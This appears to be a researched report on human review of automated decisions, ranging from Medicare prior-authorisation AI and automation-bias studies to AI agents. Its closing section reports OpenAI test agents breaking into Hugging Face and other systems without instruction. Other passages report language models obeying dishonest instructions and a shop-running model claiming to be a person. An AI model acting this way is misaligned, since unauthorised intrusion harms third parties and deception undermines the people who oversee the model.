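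The trial is also smaller than some critics imply. About 207,500 people with traditional Medicare in the six states had one of the treatments in 2024. EFF, a digital rights group, cites an estimate that WISeR could affect up to 6.4 million people, which counts everyone with traditional Medicare in those states.

### Paying reviewers for refusals

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a company refuses a prior authorisation request, CMS pays it a percentage of the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the region, adjusted for how accurate and quick the company's decisions are. The company earns nothing for approving a request. EFF puts the percentage at up to 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives up to 25%. The newsletter, which opposes the programme, also reports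 that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS has tried to counter this. It audits decisions and can reduce a company's pay or end its contract. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The company bears the cost of each review but gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and it loses that payment if the refusal is overturned.

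If a company's share is 20% and it wrongly refuses 100 requests for a $2,000 procedure, it stands to earn $400 for each. If doctors get 90 reversed, it keeps $4,000, which may not cover the cost of the extra reviews. If they get only five reversed, it keeps $38,000. The safeguard works well only if doctors persist, and Cigna's 5% estimate suggests that people often don't. Doctors may persist more than patients do, since they want to be paid. Even so, a fixed fee per review would be simpler and safer. Medicare already covers the review costs of the regional contractors that normally process its claims.

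The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect, because it could change decisions on patients' claims (*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026).

### The first results

EFF sued for WISeR's records and began publishing them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) draws on letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned the pattern of refusals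 at Virtix Health, in Washington. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, had such severe back pain that he couldn't walk. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Virtix refused the steroid injection his doctor had prescribed, and approval took four more weeks. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two.

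These problems look more like bad administration than faulty AI. The letters show that companies could not send out decisions on time, and little is publicly known about how the software reaches its recommendations.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first measurements in October, in the medical journal JAMA. They compared changes in the six states with those in the rest of the country, so that they would not mistake a national trend for an effect of the trial. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary".

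Service use may have fallen because the companies refused bad requests or good ones, because doctors stopped asking for approval, or because some patients were still waiting. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of treatments outside the trial did not change significantly, which makes it likely that WISeR caused the fall but doesn't show that patients were better off. To find out whether they were, CMS would need a review like the one inspectors did of Medicare Advantage, and would have to track what happened to the patients.

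Congress is divided over the trial. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that let it continue. That law expires on 11 December 2026.

### State laws that require a clinician

Several states bar health insurers from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) lists Washington, Texas and Arizona, which all take part in WISeR, among the states where AI alone can't refuse care. But states have little power over Medicare, which is federal, so these laws mainly protect people with private insurance.

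Such laws would stop an insurer from sending refusals straight from the software to the patient, but they would do less about a system like PxDx, where a doctor signed every refusal. In 2023 Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's existing rules, which require an objective and flexible review. A regulator could check for rubber-stamping by asking how long reviewers spend on each case. Cigna already sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

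California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, regulates the use of AI in treatment at hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. It places no requirements on insurers that refuse claims. From 1 January 2027, these providers may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical task that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. When AI helps guide a patient's care, the provider must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" (GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026)).

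The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Hospital groups, insurers and technology companies opposed it, arguing that its definition of AI could include widely used tools that other rules already cover, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. One draft in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) barred clinical decisions based solely on an AI system's output and required a professional who approved such a decision to exercise independent judgment. The final law drops the ban and requires only that the professional be able to exercise judgment.

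This change matters because people who can disagree with software may never do so, as experiments on human review have found. Cigna's doctors could presumably have opened any file they wanted. If an AI system ranks a nurse's 40 patients by urgency, the nurse may likewise be free to change the order but have no time to check it. The law leaves enforcement mainly to the boards that license clinicians, although the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has.

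## Tests of human review, 1999 to 2026

Many rules on automated decisions in Europe and the United States depend on a person catching the computer's mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether people can do this. They began with aircraft cockpits, where computers guided pilots long before they recommended decisions to benefit officers.

### Following a wrong instruction

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. They had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the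 aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed them 65% of the time.

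The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. But students with the aid stopped watching the gauges closely, even though they knew it could fail. They underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

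Professionals also follow wrong advice from computers. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators. The same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

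Skitka's group then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no measurable difference, nor did ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias may therefore help, but mainly when the computer recommends something wrong. It may do little for a sick patient whom a program ranks as low priority, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

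Telling people they will have to answer for their performance doesn't reliably help either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots did no better when the experimenters made them accountable. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people.

### Giving up on a better formula

People can also trust a computer too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In three, people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, and others saw the results of a person's forecasts, of both or of neither. They then chose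 whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's, which were usually their own.

People made larger errors than the model in every experiment, by 15% to 29% in the student task and 90% to 97% in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it work. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not put participants off relying on that person in the same way.

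In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. A manager could use this finding to persuade staff to accept a good model. But a reviewer who adjusts a score by two points may wrongly feel that she has examined the case.

The evidence for mistrust of algorithms is mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and note that earlier studies of mistrust dealt partly with matters of taste, such as jokes and films. Feedback probably explains some of the difference. Dietvorst's participants learned the correct answer after each practice forecast, so they saw all the model's mistakes. An official who approves benefit suspensions seldom learns which were wrong. She may accept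 errors for months, then read about one in a newspaper and start overruling good decisions.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

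On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results typically spread). Results differed greatly depending on which was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

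Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens.

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who know birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, while people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one don't know when to overrule the AI, so many of their corrections are mistakes. They also found that explaining the AI's output, or showing how confident it was, made no significant difference.

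This is awkward for rules on human review, because organisations usually bring in a system when they expect it to outperform their staff. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, while a reviewer's usual job is to stop the occasional terrible decision. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if she stops an insurer from sending home a patient who can't stand up. The experiments also varied widely. Laboratory volunteers rarely have information that the AI lacks, though a caseworker often does.

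### Job applicants, colonoscopies and mammograms

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the same problem with newer software and in working hospitals. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. An employer that relied on these participants to correct the software's bias would have removed very little of it, though recruiters might resist the recommendations more than online volunteers with no stake in the hiring.

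A person who works with software for long enough may also become less able to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors at these clinics found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the months before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors' workload had also changed, so the AI may not explain the whole fall.

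The best field evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by the usual two radiologists or with the help of software. The software scored the images and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers appearing between screenings.

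The software selected images for more attention, and trained people still looked at every image. This procedure differs from most of the ones that failed because no radiologist had the job of approving the software's decisions.

### Two errors an hour

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases an hour and the system is wrong in 2% of them. She has

3,600 seconds ÷ 100 = 36 seconds

for each case, which is generous compared with the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors took. The two wrong decisions get 72 seconds between them. The remaining 58 minutes and 48 seconds go to decisions that were right.

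She doesn't know which two are wrong. If a proper check means opening the file and takes six minutes, she can check ten cases an hour and will find an error about once every five hours. She has to approve the other 90 each hour unread or let them pile up.

If she tries to judge all 100 quickly, she may add more errors than she removes. If she catches half of the errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the correct decisions, she leaves one error in place and creates about two new ones. That makes about three wrong decisions an hour instead of two. At that catch rate, she improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrules less than about 1% of the correct decisions. Some errors also do more harm than others. If she is reviewing refusals of medical care, wrongly paying for two treatments may be much better than wrongly refusing one.

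Rare errors are also harder to see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors were easier to see for the officer reviewing the invented council's fraud flags, because most of the flags were wrong.

More time won't help a reviewer who has only a credit score and nothing to check it against. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training and new procedures, the usual responses to over-reliance on computers, don't address all of its causes.

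Reviewers may also face consequences for disagreeing with a computer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Staff could correct the result, but their handbook said that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the algorithm advised them against making corrections, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves", which they did not have to do if they accepted the result. Staff rarely corrected anything.

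### Reviewers who noticed

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls reporting possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time, the system miscalculated some scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones, and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

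The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. They were like Meehl's colleague who knows about the broken leg, though their information was less certain. Similarly, a manager who knows that an employee was at the dentist can correct software that recorded only a late arrival. An organisation that wants useful review should therefore ask what the reviewer will know that the system doesn't. A reviewer who knows nothing more than the system will probably add little except delay.

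### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee such algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He also thought the policies could do harm by making unreliable or discriminatory systems look acceptable. A government can promise that an official will make the final decision without fixing the system itself. If the system then hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

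The second part of the argument matters more. A useless safeguard wastes money, but if legislators approve a bad system because of it, it also leads to damage that would not otherwise have happened. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores in sentencing partly because judges still made the final decision, though there was little evidence that they could tell a good score from a bad one.

Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Amsterdam did something similar when it tested Smart Check and dropped it after a disappointing pilot. But a council can approve a report without examining it carefully, just as an official can approve a flag, and systems change after approval. The approach also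 suits public agencies better than private lenders, which are unlikely to hold public hearings on their scorecards. A regulator could still require lenders to show that their reviewers catch errors.

There are also good reasons to keep requiring a human reviewer. The Allegheny staff show that review can work. The requirement gives people someone to complain to and regulators a rule they can enforce. The AP could fine Uber without first proving how often its software was wrong, because nobody had looked at the drivers' cases. That benefit depends partly on people knowing their rights, and PPC Land reports that in a 2026 AP survey nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about the right to human intervention.

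Proper review can also protect people indirectly, because it costs money. Cigna found it worthwhile to refuse small bills only once its doctors could refuse them in batches. A rule that forced insurers to read each file before refusing a bill might therefore save patients money, even if the doctors agreed with the software every time.

Green's evidence is strong enough that no agency should be able to cite a human reviewer as proof that its system is safe, but it doesn't justify removing the reviewer.

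### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person, such as a human reviewer, can take the blame despite having had limited control over it, while the technology's reputation stays intact. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who worked with confusing instruments during the 1979 accident.

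On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people walking across the road outside a marked crossing. The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.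 Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The investigators also criticised how Uber managed its operators. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded whether operators were watching the road, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Investigators concluded that she was streaming a television programme on her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force if she had been watching the road. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages on another device. The safety board named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there among the contributing factors.

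In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Elish's idea describes the outcome well. The only person prosecuted was the one nearest to the failure, and she had designed neither the software nor the job. Skitka's experiments had shown almost 20 years earlier that people stop watching when a mostly reliable computer watches for them, so Uber should have expected operators' attention to drift. But Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear instruction to watch the road, and streaming a programme is different from letting attention drift. It was reasonable to hold her partly responsible.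 It seems unfair that no court had to consider whether anyone at Uber was criminally responsible too. The subpostmasters convicted over Horizon are a clearer example of a moral crumple zone, since many of them had done nothing wrong.

### The Dutch criteria

The AP's March 2025 draft explains how to make human intervention meaningful enough that a decision no longer counts as solely automated under Article 22. It groups its questions under people, technology, process and governance. The evidence supports some of its suggestions much better than others.

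| What the draft suggests | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can use information the system lacks | Good support from Allegheny County |
| Reviewers have enough time, without quotas that rush them | Necessary for opening a file, but people with time to check often don't |
| Reviewers can overrule the system without fear of punishment | Polish staff who feared questions rarely corrected it |
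| The screen explains the score | Explanations made no significant difference in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled |
| Training covers automation bias | Students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events |
| Several people share the review | A second person made no difference in Skitka's simulator, though colleagues with different expertise might |

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. This avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure you see, and it keeps reviewers in practice, which the Polish colonoscopy results suggest they need. Another good suggestion is to mix randomly chosen cases in with the flagged ones, so reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious.

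The draft's best idea is for the organisation to plant misleading data or wrong outputs and count how many the reviewers detect. If it hides one such case among every 100, the reviewer with 36 seconds per case will see 35 of them in a 35-hour week. If she catches ten, her employer has good reason to think most real errors are getting through too. Airports already test X-ray staff by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. The organisation must make sure no planted decision reaches a real person, and the AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm. Using the results to judge the process rather than punish individuals would reduce that risk.

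But the draft makes planted errors optional. It says it is not a checklist, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give good answers to nearly every question about training, screens and procedures even if its reviewers caught almost no errors.

The AP published the final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for continuing checks using measures such as how often reviewers overrule the system. That rate is easy to count but can be misleading, because in the example above a perfect reviewer would overrule two decisions in every 100, and so would one who picked two at random. Planting errors would make it possible to distinguish the two reviewers within a week or two.

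The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax office, the Belastingdienst, to send it a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its automated selection tools. The office's risk model had helped choose parents for checks in the childcare benefits affair. In its response, the office listed the regulator's concerns. One was that people did not always carry out a meaningful review after the software had selected someone, or that the office could not yet show that they did.

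## Chatbots and AI agents that act for organisations, 2024 to 2026

Human review is easiest when software makes a recommendation and then waits. It gets harder when an AI agent also sends the email, places the order or changes the file.

Even a crude scorecard is a written rule. Anyone with access to Ruth Cole's could see that she lost 30 points for having been in a job for eight months. If a shop tells a language model to "refund customers who have a good reason", nobody at the shop has written down what counts as a good reason, so that is left to the model. The shop can ask the model to explain a refusal, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

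An agent may also take dozens of steps after a single instruction. To book a conference trip it might search for flights, log in to an account, fill in a form and pay. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and nothing corrects a mistake. The chance of finishing without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

This is too pessimistic, because agents correct some of their own mistakes, but it shows how software that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can often fail at a long task. The money may be gone before anyone checks the result.

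Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI companies' models, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail. Companies use other AI systems to monitor them instead, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Knight Capital's staff also struggled with the speed of a faulty program in 2012, but that program did only one thing.

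Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn against treating the word "autonomous" as an explanation. If an agent deletes a company's live database, someone gave it permission to delete data, and someone decided to use it there.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. A chatbot on the site answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

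Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. Three months later, after many emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

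In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". That was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument, though news reports often attribute the idea to the airline itself.

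He reasoned that a company must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but could not say why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The two fares listed in the ruling add up to C$1,640.36, but he used a total of C$1,630.36, apparently by mistake, so Moffatt got C$10 too little.

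The ruling is well known partly because it is short and funny, but companies shouldn't draw broad conclusions from it. A small-claims tribunal decided it on paper, and other courts don't have to follow it. Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that had a good lawyer and displayed a clear warning beside its chatbot might do better.

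The chatbot may not have used a language model, since it gave the advice a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not depend on whether it did. Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which already held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A chatbot that writes a new answer each time might give the next customer the correct rule, so a customer without a copy could find it very hard to prove what answer they had received.

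### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then run by Elon Musk, sent Sahil Lavingia to the VA. He was a software engineer who had never worked in government or health care. He started on 17 March and by the next day had written the first version of a tool for picking out contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, and interviewed Lavingia about both.

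The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's term for one the VA could do without. Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag, among other things, diversity programmes and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. The instructions did not define diversity programmes or cover which contracts federal law requires and how the VA works.

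The instructions were in plain English, but they didn't make clear which contracts to flag. The model flagged several contracts for internet service because an internet connection is "multiple layers removed" from patient care, though a modern hospital can't run without one. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had found no information about that contract and treated the work as administrative.

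The model also recorded about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone could have seen that so many identical values were suspicious without reading a contract, and the correct figures were in a public database.

Some of this came from old technology. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for, while newer ones could have taken in more than 50 times as much text. But a better model would still have had to guess what "directly" meant. ProPublica found that the later clarifications in the instructions dealt only with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set had followed a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough". Such clarifications move the threshold for flagging a contract, as Anna Reid's council could move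 the threshold on its fraud score, but here the size of the change isn't recorded as a number. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that staff could do the work, but Lavingia said a hiring freeze stopped the VA from taking on people to do it at the time.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, replied that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times before cancelling or reducing any contract. Lavingia also said that people made the final decisions and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values. He said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says".

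It is hard to tell how good the review was. Reporters found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA put its total cancellations at nearly 600, and Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655, according to ProPublica. Since the tool had flagged over three times as many, reviewers must have rejected or not yet reached most of its suggestions. Some cancellations may have been justified, and some might have happened without the tool.

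Many VA staff couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If reviewers of the tool's list worked under similar rules, they could hardly have explained why a hospital needs its ceiling lifts inspected. ProPublica reported that two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. They complained that the VA had never supplied a complete and accurate list of what it had cancelled. Without that list and the reasons for each decision, nobody outside the VA can check the claim that a person decided.

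### A shop run by a language model

In a 2025 trial with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a very small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad on which customers paid. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

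According to its instructions in *Project Vend*, quoted by Willison, the AI agent owned the business, should make a profit by selling popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and exchange messages with customers over the office chat system.

In the first phase the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model did not take the offer. It gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes, a novelty item, for a fraction of their cost. For a short time it sent messages claiming to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

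A human shopkeeper who sold cubes at a loss would probably notice after the first few. The model had been trained to help whoever wrote to it. That is a good quality in an assistant, but it loses a shopkeeper money because customers who ask for discounts are also asking for help.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave the shop better tools, including software to track customers. It also opened shops in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. Anthropic reported that weeks in which the business lost money largely disappeared. But customers could still manipulate the model, and it made legal mistakes. It was ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. It also offered to hire a guard for less than California's minimum wage.

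A verdict based only on the first phase would have been out of date within months. It is less clear what caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the organisation of the business during the same period. The company was also reporting on its own product. The customers were friendly Anthropic staff trying to get cheap tungsten, whereas a real business has to deal with professional fraudsters.

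A loss of a few hundred dollars is a reasonable price for finding this out, and the tungsten cubes left nobody unable to pay their rent. A firm that wants to use an agent could run the same kind of trial, with little money at stake and the firm bearing the losses.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The people who gave instructions to the VA's tool and to the shop were clear about the result they wanted but vague about what the software should do. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether giving orders this way makes people less honest.

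In the main experiments, participants rolled a die and were paid according to the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report for them. One group wrote rules for what the machine should report for each roll. Another chose the machine's training data from examples that varied in honesty. A third group set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit".

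| How the number got reported | Share of participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote the machine's rules | About 75% |
| They chose its training examples | About 50% |
| They set its goal | 12% to 16% |

Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to put the lie into words, while someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't, and can perhaps avoid thinking about what the machine will do. Misunderstanding may explain part of the gap, since a participant who picks a middle setting might see it as a fair compromise and not as a request for some lying. Such a misunderstanding would worry a business nearly as much, because the false reports are the same either way.

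The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, then gave those instructions to language models and to people. According to the summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating made the models comply less often, but usually didn't stop them.

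The stakes were small and no victim was identifiable, so these percentages won't carry over to an insurer or a debt collector. But a manager who would never tell staff to refuse valid claims may still be willing to tell a system to cut costs by 8%. Human staff provide some protection against such orders because a few will refuse, complain or talk to a reporter, as former employees of Cigna and NaviHealth did. A company that replaces them with agents loses that protection, probably without noticing.

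### OpenAI's agents and the people they affected

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. No one at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI attributed the break-in to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the break-in and called it "the most severe activity of this kind" that it has found from its models.

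Other organisations besides Hugging Face were affected. In May an attack involving hundreds of software packages had forced the registry RubyGems to stop accepting new users, and independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and reportedly tried to get into the systems of the US Department of Commerce and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties".

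The Australian case raises the hardest problem of accountability. Someone refused a loan knows about the refusal, but a patient whose details are on a government website cannot tell that an agent has got in, and must rely on the developer to tell the government and the government to tell the public. If the developer spends weeks working out what happened before it tells anyone, the people affected are unprotected in the meantime. A company should therefore have to disclose both what its agent did and when the company first knew.

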